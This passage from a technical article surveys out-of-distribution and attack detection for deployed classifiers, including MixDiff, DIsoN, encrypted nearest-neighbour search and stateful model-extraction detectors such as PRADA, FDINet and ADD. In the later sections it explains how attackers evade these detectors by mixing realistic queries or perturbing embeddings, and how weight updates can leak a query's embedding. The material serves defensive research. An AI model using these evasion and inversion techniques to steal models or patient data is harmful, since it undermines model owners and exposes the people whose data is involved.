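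ClaFR had the best average on both networks, but on the ResNet-50 it was best on only one of the five collections, photographs of textures, where it missed 17.27%. Nearest neighbours did better on two collections of scenes and one of nature photographs. The Mahalanobis score is a weak baseline here because the comparison omits the version with scaled embeddings, which Müller and Hein found much more reliable.

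The choice of network may also have helped ClaFR. The ResNet-50 had contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in the embedding space. The MobileNet used its publicly released weights, so it is closer to what a host would normally receive. On that network, ClaFR led nearest neighbours by two percentage points. On a network that sorts small photographs into 10 classes, ClaFR missed 23.49% of OOD images and ASH missed 21.19%. With 100 classes, ClaFR had the lowest miss rate of all the methods but still missed 68.41%.

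Even so, a host without training data seems to lose little accuracy by using ClaFR, and it saves a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues measured 0.012 milliseconds per query and 12 megabytes of storage for ClaFR, against 8.26 milliseconds and about 20 gigabytes for a nearest-neighbour search. When the owner updates the model, the host can decompose the new weights itself, without waiting for new class means or embeddings.

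None of these tests covered a model with only two classes, like the X-ray firm's model with its two diagnoses. The number of useful directions can't exceed the number of classes, so this model has at most two out of 512. Normal X-rays may still lie mostly along those two directions, but the hospital would have to check that on its own images before relying on S.

### Comparing how two inputs change

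A customer of a remote service cannot see the model's embeddings, but can change the input and see how the answer changes. *MixDiff*, the method of Lee and colleagues, is based on the idea that a network's confidence is easier to disrupt when its answer is wrong. When they blended a picture of a camel into the photograph of the train, the regions that had led the network to see a bus lost much of their influence. Blending the same camel into a photograph of a real bus had much less effect.

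The customer first sends the query and notes the predicted class. It then takes some normal examples of that class from its own collection, and a set of *auxiliary* images, which can be almost anything. It blends the query with each auxiliary image **a**_i, pixel by pixel, in several proportions λ_r:

λ_r **x** + (1 − λ_r) **a**_i.

It blends the normal examples with the same auxiliary images in the same proportions. For each combination, it sends the blended images to the service and computes an uncertainty score from the answers. Call the score s_ir for the blended query and s\*_ir for the normal examples, whose answers the customer averages before scoring them. With *N* auxiliary images and *R* proportions, the result is

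MixDiff = (1/RN) Σ_r Σ_i (s_ir − s\*_ir).

The customer multiplies this by a constant and adds it to the uncertainty of the original, unblended query.

For example, suppose uncertainty is 1 minus the top probability, and a strange query and a normal X-ray both have a top probability of 0.95, so their uncertainty is 0.05. Blending each with the same auxiliary image lowers the top probability to 0.60 for the query and 0.85 for the X-ray. Their uncertainties are now 0.40 and 0.15, a difference of 0.25. With a constant of 2, the query's final score is 0.05 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.55. If the query had reacted exactly as the normal X-ray did, its score would have stayed at 0.05.

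Lee and colleagues used 15 normal examples per class, so a customer of the X-ray service would need 30 images with known diagnoses. Without diagnoses, the customer can instead pick the unlabelled images whose answers most resemble the query's. That version raised the average AUROC almost as much as the labelled one.

The larger burden is the number of queries. With the 14 auxiliary images and seven proportions that Lee and colleagues chose, the customer must send 98 extra queries for each one they want checked. If the auxiliary images stay the same, the customer can process the normal examples in advance, which for two classes takes another 2 × 15 × 98 = 2,940 queries. In one test, MixDiff began to improve on the plain score with only two extra queries, so a customer who pays for each answer might settle for that. Sending a hundred variants of every X-ray could also cause trouble with the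 owner, because somebody searching for an adversarial example also sends many variants of an image.

For this price the improvement is modest. The table gives the average AUROC over five collections of small photographs, by what the service returns.

| What the service returns | Score | Without MixDiff | With MixDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Energy | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Probabilities | Maximum probability | 87.5% | 88.9% |
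| Probabilities | Entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| Class name only | None possible | 50% (guessing) | 63.2% |

On one of the five collections, Lee and colleagues also report FPR95 as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, where lower is again better. Entropy alone flagged 58.8% of normal images, and adding MixDiff reduced this only to 58.4%. The gain was larger when the network often misclassified normal images. On a set where it misclassified half of them, MixDiff raised the AUROC of entropy from 78.98% to 83.50%.

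The method also works on text. Lee and colleagues blended two passages by joining them end to end, and the average AUROC of entropy rose from 89.44% to 89.87% on four collections of requests to banks, insurers and other services.

They also tested MixDiff against an attacker who knew the network's weights and altered each OOD image slightly to make the network more confident about it. On one collection, this reduced the AUROC of entropy from 89.88% to 13.77%, so the altered images usually scored as more normal than the normal ones. Adding MixDiff raised the AUROC to 31.77%, and using the MixDiff term alone raised it to 40.28%, which is still worse than guessing. An attacker without the weights would find such alterations harder to compute. But this attack targeted entropy, and one that targeted MixDiff might lower its AUROC further.

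### Why the training recipe matters

All three approaches depend on how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which depends partly on how the owner trained it. Krumpl and colleagues measured this effect using 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training recipe. The table compares two detectors across four of these recipes, with nature photographs as the OOD images. One detector uses the highest logit, which is closely related to the energy score. The other, ReAct, caps unusually strong internal activations before scoring.

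| Recipe | Classification accuracy | FPR95, highest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp (training on blends of two images) | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 (both of these, and more) | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct was by far the better detector on the plain network but the worse one on the most accurate network. The newer recipes compress the embeddings and also narrow the range of the highest logits, so normal and unfamiliar images overlap more. ReAct relies on a pattern of strong activations that plain training produces and these recipes largely remove.

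A host that receives only a finished model can't tell from its accuracy which kind it has. If the host installs the detector with the best published results, it may get one that researchers developed on plain networks. Recalibrating the threshold on normal traffic doesn't reveal a bad match, and the share of missed attacks can double unnoticed. A bad match can also arise later, when the owner replaces the model with a more accurate one.

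Krumpl and colleagues recommend distance scores for such models, but the host can't easily use them because they need statistics from the training data or a good substitute. GRAM, another detector they recommend, needs the same statistics. It compares correlations between internal features with those seen in normal images, and its average AUROC over all the networks was only 1.74 percentage points below its result on the plain one. Among the scores that use only the outputs, a generalised form of entropy called GEN lost very little as accuracy rose above the plain network's, so it is a reasonable choice for a host that knows nothing about the recipe.

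The study did not include ClaFR or MixDiff. ClaFR depends on the shape of the embeddings, which these recipes change. MixDiff may have trouble with networks trained with MixUp, because those networks have already learned to handle blended images. Lee and colleagues used only CLIP models in their image tests. Krumpl and colleagues limited their main study to the ResNet-50, but a smaller check on four vision transformers, a newer design, gave similar results.

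The owner could remove much of this uncertainty without sharing any training data. It could tell the host how it trained the model, including whether it blended images or softened the training labels. Better still, it could run several detectors itself on normal images kept out of training and on public collections of OOD images. It could then publish the results with each new version of the model and recommend a detector and a threshold. The host would still need to check the threshold on its own traffic, because X-rays from a different scanner may score differently.

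For a remote service, the owner could also return logits, or compute a score such as S and send it with each answer. Either would spare honest customers MixDiff's hundred extra queries, but would also help attackers, who could use the score to adjust a query until it looks normal. Tramèr and colleagues found that returning less also makes a model harder to copy, but if a service returns only class names, an honest customer is left with MixDiff's 63.2%.

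## Comparing a query with training data that never leaves the owner

In the X-ray example, the firm has the training images, the hospital has the queries, and neither may give its images to the other. They can still compare the images in at least two ways. With Decentralized Isolation Networks (DIsoN), the method of Wagner and colleagues, both sites train a classifier together and exchange only its weights. With encrypted nearest-neighbour search, the hospital sends an encrypted embedding, and the firm computes distances from it without being able to read it.

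### How DIsoN scores a query

For every query, DIsoN trains a new two-class classifier to separate the query from the owner's training images. If the query shows a pacemaker and the training images do not, the classifier soon learns to separate them. If the query is an ordinary X-ray, the classifier has to find some small peculiarity, which takes longer. The score is the number of training rounds needed to separate them, and a low number means the query is probably out-of-distribution (OOD). The idea comes from isolation forests, an older method that counts how many splits a decision tree needs to separate one example from the rest.

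The owner starts with the layers of its disease classifier that produce the embedding. It adds an untrained output layer, which gives the probability that an input is the query, and sends the network to the host. In each round, the owner trains its copy on training images, with 0 as the correct answer, while the host trains its own copy on the query, with 1 as the correct answer. The host then returns its weights θ_T, and the owner averages them with its own weights θ_S:

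θ_new = αθ_S + (1 − α)θ_T.

Wagner and colleagues set α to 0.8. The owner sends the average to the host, and both sites continue from there.

Before each round, both sites test the averaged network. Training stops when the network has assigned the query a probability above 0.5 in five tests in a row and classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly. If this never happens, training stops after a fixed maximum number of rounds (100 for chest X-rays), and the query's score is that maximum.

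A network can easily memorise a single image, so it would quickly learn to isolate even a normal X-ray. Both sites therefore randomly alter their images during training, for example by rotating or cropping them. This raised the AUROC by 13.69 percentage points on skin photographs, but by only 2.76 on chest X-rays.

In a variant called CC-DIsoN, the host runs the disease classifier on the query and tells the owner the predicted class. The owner then trains only on images of that class. An ordinary X-ray of an enlarged heart is harder to isolate from other X-rays of enlarged hearts than from a mixed collection, while an X-ray showing a pacemaker is easy to isolate from either.

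### Why averaging can replace pooling the images

If the query and the training images were on one computer, each training batch could contain some of both. With a single copy of the query, the network could be right almost every time by assigning everything to the training class, so the batch contains several copies. Suppose it has 16 training images and 4 copies of the query. Let g_S be the average gradient of the 16 images (the direction in which each weight would increase the error) and g_T the gradient of the query. One step of ordinary gradient descent with step size η changes the weights θ to

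θ − η(16g_S + 4g_T)/20 = θ − η(0.8g_S + 0.2g_T).

When the sites are separate and each takes one step, the owner gets θ_S = θ − ηg_S and the host gets θ_T = θ − ηg_T. Their weighted average is

0.8(θ − ηg_S) + 0.2(θ − ηg_T) = θ − η(0.8g_S + 0.2g_T),

which is the same result. In general, α is the number of training images in the batch divided by the size of the whole batch, here 16/20 = 0.8.

For example, if the model has a single weight of 1, the step size is 0.1, and the gradients are 2 for the training images and −3 for the query, the owner's weight becomes 0.8 and the host's becomes 1.3. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.9. In central training, the average gradient is (16 × 2 − 4 × 3)/20 = 1, so the weight also becomes 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9.

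In the experiments, averaging the weights only approximates central training. Wagner and colleagues let each site take about as many steps per round as one pass through the training data requires, so that the sites exchange weights less often. After the first step, the two copies of the model differ, so the sites compute their gradients at different weights. Most of the experiments also used Adam, a training method that rescales the change to each weight separately, so averaging would not exactly reproduce central training even after one step.

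### Results on medical images

Wagner and colleagues tested 12 detection tasks on four types of medical image. Three tasks were to find objects that the training images lacked: pacemakers in chest X-rays, rulers in skin photographs and text in breast ultrasound scans. The table gives AUROC first and FPR95 second, both in per cent. CIDER and PALM shape the embeddings while the owner trains the main model, then score a query by its Mahalanobis distance.

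| Method | Chest X-ray | Skin | Ultrasound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 55.5 / 90.0 | 72.7 / 60.6 | 60.8 / 73.2 | 63.0 / 74.6 |
| ViM | 67.7 / 78.6 | 70.6 / 71.8 | 56.5 / 69.6 | 64.9 / 73.4 |
| PALM | 69.9 / 79.2 | 76.2 / 62.0 | 59.6 / 76.8 | 68.6 / 72.7 |
| CIDER | 77.7 / 68.5 | 83.4 / 60.6 | 61.0 / 85.7 | 74.0 / 71.6 |
| DIsoN | 81.4 / 73.6 | 86.4 / 50.0 | 67.0 / 78.6 | 78.3 / 67.4 |
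| CC-DIsoN | 83.9 / 60.5 | 88.0 / 40.1 | 66.6 / 67.9 | 79.5 / 56.2 |

CC-DIsoN had the best average on both measures, but it would still miss many unusual images. If FPR95 has its usual meaning, a threshold that rejects 5% of normal chest X-rays would accept 60.5% of X-rays that show pacemakers. The ultrasound figures are uncertain because the test set had only 56 normal images, so the threshold depends on about three of them.

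The other nine tasks used small images of stained tissue. In seven of them, the OOD images came from other types of cancer, some of them in dogs, and often from different scanners or staining procedures. CC-DIsoN averaged an AUROC of 69.0% and an FPR95 of 80.9% across these seven. The best competing averages were 64.5% (PALM) and 81.8% (ViM), so CC-DIsoN had almost no advantage at the usual threshold. In the last two tasks, the OOD images came from other kinds of medical tests. CC-DIsoN separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98.3% and an FPR95 of 5.0%, but PALM did better, with 99.4% and 0.8%.

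The comparison omits the nearest-neighbour score, the most obvious alternative for an owner that has kept its training images. The results therefore don't show how much of DIsoN's advantage comes from using the training data directly and how much from training a new classifier. The new training could matter because a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts may barely respond to a pacemaker. The embedding would then hardly change, and a distance between embeddings would reveal little. DIsoN can adjust the layers that produce the embedding until they respond to the pacemaker.

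### Time and cooperation

Checking each query took about 40 seconds to 4 minutes, depending on the type of image. At that rate, one graphics processor can check between 360 and 2,160 queries a day. Finding a threshold from 1,000 normal images would take between 11 and 67 hours, and the owner would have to repeat this whenever it changed the model.

Network traffic may add to the delay. The classifier, a ResNet18, has about 11 million weights, which take up roughly 45 megabytes at four bytes each. They are sent in both directions every round, which takes about seven seconds over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A query that runs for all 100 rounds would involve nine gigabytes of traffic.

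Normal queries take the most rounds, so honest customers wait longest. The sites could shorten the wait by stopping as soon as a query reaches the threshold, since more rounds can't change the result. The host also needs hardware that can train a network, which rules out many phones and other small devices. *Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation* proposes dividing the work differently between a cloud service and a device, so that the device does not have to train anything.

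None of the 12 tasks involved an attacker. If a rival copied the model using ordinary X-rays, those images would presumably be hard to isolate. A training image sent to test for membership should be among the hardest to isolate, because the same image has the label 1 at the hospital and 0 at the firm. An adversarial example might be easy to isolate if its alteration is consistent enough for the new classifier to learn. But the random rotations and crops make the network less likely to rely on superficial details, which may include the alteration.

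DIsoN also depends on an honest host, so the owner can't use it to police a customer who controls the host. A hospital that wants to know whether it can trust a diagnosis has good reason to cooperate. But a dishonest customer with its own copy of the model could return each set of weights unchanged. The classifier would then probably never learn to recognise the query, and the query would get the highest possible score.

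### What the exchanged weights reveal

DIsoN keeps the images and embeddings at their own sites, but the weights the sites exchange depend on them. Researchers have developed *gradient inversion* attacks that reconstruct training inputs from the updates that sites exchange in federated learning. The attacker starts with a guessed image, computes the update it would have produced, and changes the guess until the computed update matches the real one. Wagner and colleagues report no such attack on DIsoN in the June 2025 version of their paper, so their results don't show how private the exchange is.

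The query is more exposed than the training data. Most federated updates mix many images, but the host's update in DIsoN comes from the query alone. *GUIDE* (2025), which presents a newer attack, criticises an earlier test on single-image updates as unrealistic for practical federated learning, but DIsoN does produce such updates. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the correct label, since earlier work often recovered it from the last layer's gradients. In DIsoN the query's label is always 1, so the owner already knows it.

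If each site took only one ordinary gradient step, the owner could compute the query's embedding exactly. The output layer usually multiplies the embedding **φ** by weights **w**, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability p. One step on the query then changes the weights by η(1 − p)**φ** and the constant by η(1 − p), so dividing the first change by the second gives **φ**. For example, if two weights rise by 0.04 and 0.03 and the constant by 0.05, the embedding is (0.8, 0.6). According to *Wally* (2024), a paper on private search, a server can potentially invert the embedding of a personal photo and infer sensitive information from it. The X-ray firm would be well placed to try, because it designed the network and has thousands of similar images to guide the reconstruction.

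This division no longer works after many Adam steps on randomly altered versions of the query. That makes an attack harder but does not prove privacy. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites near-perfect reconstruction only for shallow networks, and a ResNet18 is deeper. But *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks on large batches and attacks that combine information from several rounds, and a normal query in DIsoN may run for dozens of rounds.

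The host learns something too. It receives only the average, but it knows its own contribution, so if it also knows α it can compute the owner's weights:

θ_S = (θ_new − 0.2θ_T)/0.8.

These weights come from thousands of training images, which makes it harder to reconstruct any one image, but the weights may still reveal general facts about the collection. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks that use updates to infer hidden attributes of a training set. In CC-DIsoN, the host also chooses which class the owner trains on, and it can choose the rarest one. If that class contains a dozen patients, every update reflects only those patients' data.

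The standard privacy protections are poorly suited to this check. Secure aggregation lets each participant see only the combined update of all sites. With two sites, either one can subtract its own update and recover the other's. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* shows that even with more participants, combining updates does not by itself make them private. The owner could protect its patients by adding noise, as in differential privacy, because the score depends on the collection as a whole. If the hospital protected its query the same way, the noise would have to make any two queries look alike, and the check could no longer detect attacks.

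### Searching encrypted embeddings

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. For a nearest-neighbour check, the hospital computes the embedding **z** of a query with its copy of the model, encrypts it and sends it to the firm. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance to a training embedding **t** is

‖**z** − **t**‖² = 2 − 2(z₁t₁ + z₂t₂ + … + z_d t_d).

The firm knows every t_j, so it only has to multiply each encrypted z_j by t_j and add the results. If **z** is (0.8, 0.6) and **t** is (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 0.96 and the squared distance is 0.08, but the firm sees only an encrypted version of each. Finding the smallest distances is harder because the firm can't compare numbers it can't read, and the hospital should not see all the distances.

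Many encrypted search systems solve a different problem. *Amora* (2026), for instance, protects the query but assumes the database is public. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (2026) describes PRECO as relying on two servers that must not collude, so the firm would have to involve a second company.

*SANNS* (Chen, Chillotti and colleagues, 2019) protects both the query and the data with a single server. It selects the nearest neighbours with a garbled circuit, which lets two parties compute a result from their secret inputs without showing them to each other. On a fast network with one processor thread, searching a million 128-number embeddings took about 35 seconds. Dividing the embeddings into clusters and searching only the closest clusters reduced this to about 8 seconds, but missed up to one in ten of the true nearest neighbours. On a slower connection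 between the east and west of the United States, the same searches took 161 and 64 seconds, because each sends gigabytes of data.

Later systems send much less data. *PANTHER* (Li, Huang and colleagues) keeps both sides' data private and searches ten million embeddings in 23 seconds. *Holo-NN* (Gipson, 2026) compresses the whole collection in advance into one large matrix, which the server multiplies by the encrypted query. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (Isozaki, Bratina and Kim, 2026) measures full scans of smaller collections and a faster search of 1.39 billion embeddings.

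| System | Embeddings searched | Time per query | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANNS, full scan | 1 million | 35 s | 5.4 GB |
| SANNS, clusters | 10 million | 31 s | 6.1 GB |
| PANTHER | 10 million | 23 s | 318 MB |
| Holo-NN | 1 million | 0.26–0.82 s | 2–5 MB |
| Full scan on one graphics processor | 16,384 | 0.32 s | Not given |
| Full scan on one graphics processor | 32,768 | 1.20 s | Not given |

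(The SANNS figures leave out a preparation step that the clustered version needs once per customer.)

The times come from different hardware and networks, so they show only rough magnitudes. Wagner and colleagues had 22,345 X-rays for training after setting aside 1,000 for testing, which puts their training set between the last two rows in size. In those rows, however, Isozaki and colleagues assume that the person searching owns the data and wants to hide it from the server, whereas the firm needs to hide its data from the hospital. The full scan of Chen and colleagues fits the firm's case. Scaling it down to 22,345 embeddings of 512 numbers gives an estimate of about two seconds on a fast network.

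A collection of this size also avoids a leak in the billion-scale search, because the server can scan every embedding for each query, which leaves no pattern to observe. In the billion-scale search, the server opens only the clusters closest to the query. Isozaki and colleagues found that an observer who saw which clusters it opened could reconstruct 72% of the map of which clusters are neighbours. Opening fixed groups of extra clusters as decoys reduced this to about 2%.

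### What encrypted search still gives away

Encryption hides the inputs, but the hospital still learns the answer, and many answers together can reveal the data. Suppose each answer contains the exact distance to the nearest training embedding **t**. Because embeddings have length 1, each answer gives a linear equation in the coordinates of **t**. A dishonest hospital could submit 512 slightly different embeddings near the same training image and solve for the 512 coordinates, much as Tramèr and colleagues solved for the weights of a logistic regression. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern about customers who send many small variations of a query. Their system returns only the identities of the nearest neighbours, and they leave open whether such attacks succeed when embeddings have many coordinates.

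The firm should therefore return as little as possible. A yes or no on whether the k-th smallest distance exceeds the threshold is enough for the check, and finding a training embedding takes more queries with such answers than with more detailed ones. The face search of Isozaki and colleagues already returns only whether any stored face is close enough, which corresponds to k = 1. Gipson notes that a customer could rebuild the Holo-NN matrix with enough specially chosen queries, and recommends limiting the number of queries per customer and requiring proof that each query has the right form.

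SANNS and PANTHER also assume that both parties follow the protocol, although either may try to learn from the messages it receives. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for two hospitals that trust each other but may not share records. Protecting against a party that cheats is slow, and an earlier system they mention that did so needed several hours per query for 50,000 data points. None of these protocols checks that the submitted embedding belongs to the image the hospital gave the model. A customer who controls the host can therefore submit the embedding of a normal X-ray and deceive this check as easily as DIsoN.

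For the X-ray firm and a cooperative hospital, encrypted search is the better first choice. It takes seconds, and cryptographic proofs support its privacy, though they don't cover what the answers themselves reveal. It should be about as accurate as an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, but the firm would have to measure how well that search finds pacemakers. If the embeddings turn out not to capture pacemakers, DIsoN might still detect them. Its delay of a few minutes is acceptable for an X-ray that a radiologist will read in the afternoon, but the hospital would need permission to send the firm weights that could reveal the image.

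A public service that answers thousands of queries a minute could not run either method on every query. It could check a small sample, or only the queries marked as unusual by a score that takes less computation. For a language model, even searching a billion embeddings would cover only a small part of the training text.

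## Detecting attacks from a series of queries

All the checks described so far judge each query separately. A rival with its own archive of chest X-rays could copy the firm's model without setting off any of them, because its queries would be ordinary X-rays. These are also the most useful queries it could send. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found that the success of model extraction depends more on access to realistic data than on the method of choosing queries.

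Shafran and colleagues gave simulated attackers a random part of the inputs from a model's training set and trained a copy on the model's answers to them. The original classifier of small photographs had an accuracy of 95.54%. A copy made with a tenth of the training images reached 79.21%, and one made with half of them reached 92.09%. For a text classifier that judges how two sentences relate, the copies reached 77.85% and 81.94%, against 83.64% for the original. Extra queries from other collections improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the photographs, but by no more than 1.4% for one with half of them. Shafran and colleagues conclude that any defence that stops an attacker who sends only realistic inputs must also spoil the answers for honest customers.

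Shafran and colleagues also argue that such an attacker often gains little, because training a copy on the model's answers worked no better than training it on correct labels from any other source would. They estimate that labelling 60,000 photographs costs about $2,400, so an attacker who needs only 3,000 answers breaks even at $0.80 per answer. An attacker without realistic images, who must send 20 million artificial ones, breaks even at $0.00012. They make an exception for medical data, where labels are likely to cost more. A rival with undiagnosed X-rays, for example, would avoid paying radiologists to read them.

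Single-query scores also do badly on text. Liu and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to individual queries from extraction attacks, and its AUROC was 70.1%, compared with at least 97.6% in earlier published tests on unfamiliar requests. DATE, an anomaly detector for text, had an AUROC of 49.5% on the extraction queries, which is no better than guessing.

A check that stores earlier queries and analyzes them together can detect patterns that no single query shows. Security researchers call this *stateful detection*. The check must compare the queries with the account's other queries, the training data or past legitimate traffic.

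### Comparing an account's queries with each other

The early stateful checks needed no training data. A search for an adversarial example produces many variants of one image. To catch them, a host can keep a compact description of each account's recent queries, measure how close each new query is to them, and flag the account when too many are nearly identical. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this kind of near-duplicate detection in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

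PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published the same year, looks for model extraction. It measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query from the same account. PRADA assumes that an honest customer's distances follow a bell curve, and it flags an account whose distances depart too far from one. An attacker who makes new queries by altering a few starting images in fixed steps tends to produce distances that bunch around the step size. In its original tests, PRADA caught every attack without a false alarm.

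Both kinds of check work less well against later attacks. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested PRADA on a skin cancer classifier against six extraction attacks, in batches of 500 queries. PRADA caught 98% of the batches from two attacks that build their queries like adversarial examples, but only 23% to 34% of those from the other four, which used real photographs from another collection or images from a generator. With batches of 50 queries, it caught none. On text queries, Liu and colleagues found that it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers. An attacker who knows the method can also add dummy queries that restore the bell curve.

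### Comparing an account's queries with the training data

Yao and colleagues' own detector, FDINet, compares queries with a few stored training examples. For each class, the owner picks the training images that the model classifies with the highest confidence, 20 per class in the skin cancer test. When a query **x** arrives and the model assigns it to class *c*, FDINet measures the distance to each stored image **x**_{c,j} of that class at several layers of the network:

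I_{l,j} = ‖F_l(**x**) − F_l(**x**_{c,j})‖,

where F_l is the output of layer *l*. With 20 images and five layers, this gives 100 distances per query. A small second network converts them into a vote, normal or suspicious, and the score is the share of suspicious votes among 50 queries from the same account. The owner sets the threshold three standard deviations above the average score of legitimate batches.

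On the skin cancer classifier, FDINet caught between 88.7% and 99.8% of the batches from each of the six attacks, with no false alarms. On a classifier of small photographs, it caught only 80.3% and 82.0% of the batches from the two attacks that used real photographs. Yao and colleagues say this is because the attackers' photographs overlapped with the training set, the situation Shafran and colleagues warned about.

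The skin cancer figures may also be too favourable. FDINet's second network needs examples of abnormal inputs as well as training images. Yao and colleagues took the abnormal examples from the same public collection as the real photographs used in two of the attacks, although the images were different. The X-ray firm would not know which collection its attacker would use.

FDINet can also look for accounts that work together. It compares the distances of two suspicious accounts with a statistical test and treats the accounts as partners if the test finds no difference. In a simulation with 100 accounts, two to 20 of which were working together, it classified more than 91% of pairs correctly. Each account sent 50,000 queries, so the test had plenty of data. FDINet had trouble distinguishing two different attacks that used the same collection of photographs.

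An attacker who has a few of the training images and a publicly available image network can partly evade detection based on distances. He alters each query until the public network represents it much like one of the training images. On the skin cancer classifier, this reduced the detection of one attack from 88.7% to 56.4%. He can also mix in legitimate queries. He would have to send between 125,000 and 150,000 queries in total to get 50,000 attack queries past the skin cancer detector.

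For the X-ray firm, FDINet would store either 40 patients' images or the images' representations at five layers. It would therefore suit an owner that runs its own model, but would be awkward to hand to a host.

### Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, avoided most of this storage. Their detector, ADD, describes each class by the mean **μ**_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of its training embeddings. For every account it keeps the embeddings of the last *N* queries, groups them by predicted class, and computes a mean **μ**′_c and covariance Σ′_c for each group. The discrepancy for class *c* is

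d_c = ‖**μ**_c − **μ**′_c‖² + tr(Σ_c + Σ′_c − 2(Σ_c Σ′_c)^½),

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. If n_c of the *N* queries fall in class *c*, the account's score is

Σ_c (n_c / N) · d_c.

With embeddings of a single number, the discrepancy is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose a class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, and an account's queries in that class have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. These queries all lie close to the class mean, so a check on each query's distance would accept them all. ADD gives them a discrepancy of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 because they are much more alike than the training data. If 12 of the account's last 16 queries belong to this class and the other four belong to a class with a discrepancy of 1, the account's score is 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 ×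 1 = 0.73.

Grouping by class protects honest customers whose queries cover only some of the model's classes. A clinic that sends mostly images of patients with suspected heart disease will have a much higher share of enlarged hearts than the training set, but its enlarged hearts should still look like the training set's. When Mei and colleagues compared all queries with all training data at once, the detector did badly on legitimate users whose images came from only a few classes.

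The summary for two diagnoses and 512-number embeddings is about two megabytes, and it has the same privacy problems as any class mean or covariance. ADD also fills each new account's window with random training examples so that a customer's first few queries don't set off an alarm. A host without training data could probably fill the window with its own past legitimate queries instead. Sixteen queries are far too few to estimate a large covariance matrix well, so even windows of legitimate queries score well above zero. The host therefore has to set the threshold using legitimate windows of the same size.

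An extended version, ADD+, first moves each query's embedding partway towards the class means, giving more weight to classes to which the model assigns higher probability. This reduces harmless differences, such as those caused by a change of camera. The table compares the FPR95 of ADD+, the energy score and PRADA. FPR95 has its usual sense, which here means the share of attack queries that each method accepted. ADD+ used windows of 16 or 32 queries.

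| Model trained on | Legitimate queries | Attack queries | Energy | PRADA | ADD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | Same collection | Photographs, 100 other classes | 35.5% | 95.5% | 0.03% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | Another collection, 9 of the classes | Photographs, 100 other classes | 58.1% | 49.2% | 5.7% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | Same collection | Photographs, 10 other classes | 65.2% | 70.2% | 4.8% |
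| Handwritten digits | Digits from another source | Pictures of clothes | 53.1% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Flowers | Same collection | Indoor scenes | 63.5% | 17.7% | 0% |

These miss rates are much lower than those of single-query scores on similar images. In every row, however, the attacker's pictures showed different things from the pictures in the training set.

The full defence, D-ADD, returns a random answer whenever the account's score exceeds the threshold. Without it, an attacker who used photographs from another collection made a copy of the ten-class photograph model that was 87.11% accurate. With D-ADD, the copy was 12.42% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. The protected models lost at most 0.37 percentage points of accuracy on legitimate queries. Mei and colleagues measured that loss on images from the same collections as the training data, so customers with unusual images might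 get random answers more often.

D-ADD rests on the assumption that legitimate queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. Mei and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that someone with enough realistic data would have no reason to steal the model. Their argument seems wrong for X-rays, since a rival may have thousands of images and lack only the diagnoses.

Their own test with mixed queries shows that D-ADD removes the benefit of unrealistic queries but does little about realistic ones. They gave an attacker 5,000 realistic photographs, which he mixed evenly into a larger number of others. With D-ADD in place, his copy of the model reached an accuracy of only 27.46%. But a copy trained on the 5,000 realistic photographs alone reached 70.48%, so the attacker would do better to leave the others out.

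A smaller window makes it harder for an attacker to hide unrealistic queries among realistic ones. Mei and colleagues calculate that if one realistic query in ten is enough to keep a window below the threshold, an attacker with 500 realistic images can get 5,000 queries past a window of ten or more, but only 2,500 past a window of five. However, a smaller window also makes the score less reliable, because five queries give little information about a distribution. Any check that keeps a separate window for each account is also weaker against an attacker who opens many accounts.

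### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu and colleagues designed their detector for services that run language models, and it uses neither the training data nor the model. It compares a *traffic window*, a batch of queries from one account or many, with a reference set of past legitimate queries. Its only network is a general-purpose sentence encoder, which converts each query into a unit-length embedding.

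The comparison uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a statistical measure of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It relies on a *kernel* k(x, y), a function that is 1 when two embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a batch X of *m* embeddings and a batch Y of *n*, the estimate of the squared discrepancy is

MMD²(X, Y) = (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − (2/(mn)) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j).

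The first two terms are the average similarity within X and within Y. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between X and Y. If the batches come from the same distribution, members of different batches are about as similar as members of the same batch, so the result is close to zero.

Take embeddings of a single number, the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), and the batches {0, 0.2} and {2, 2.2}. Within each batch the similarity is exp(−0.02) = 0.980. The four similarities between the batches are 0.135, 0.089, 0.198 and 0.135, with an average of 0.139. The squared discrepancy is therefore

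0.980 + 0.980 − 2 × 0.139 = 1.68.

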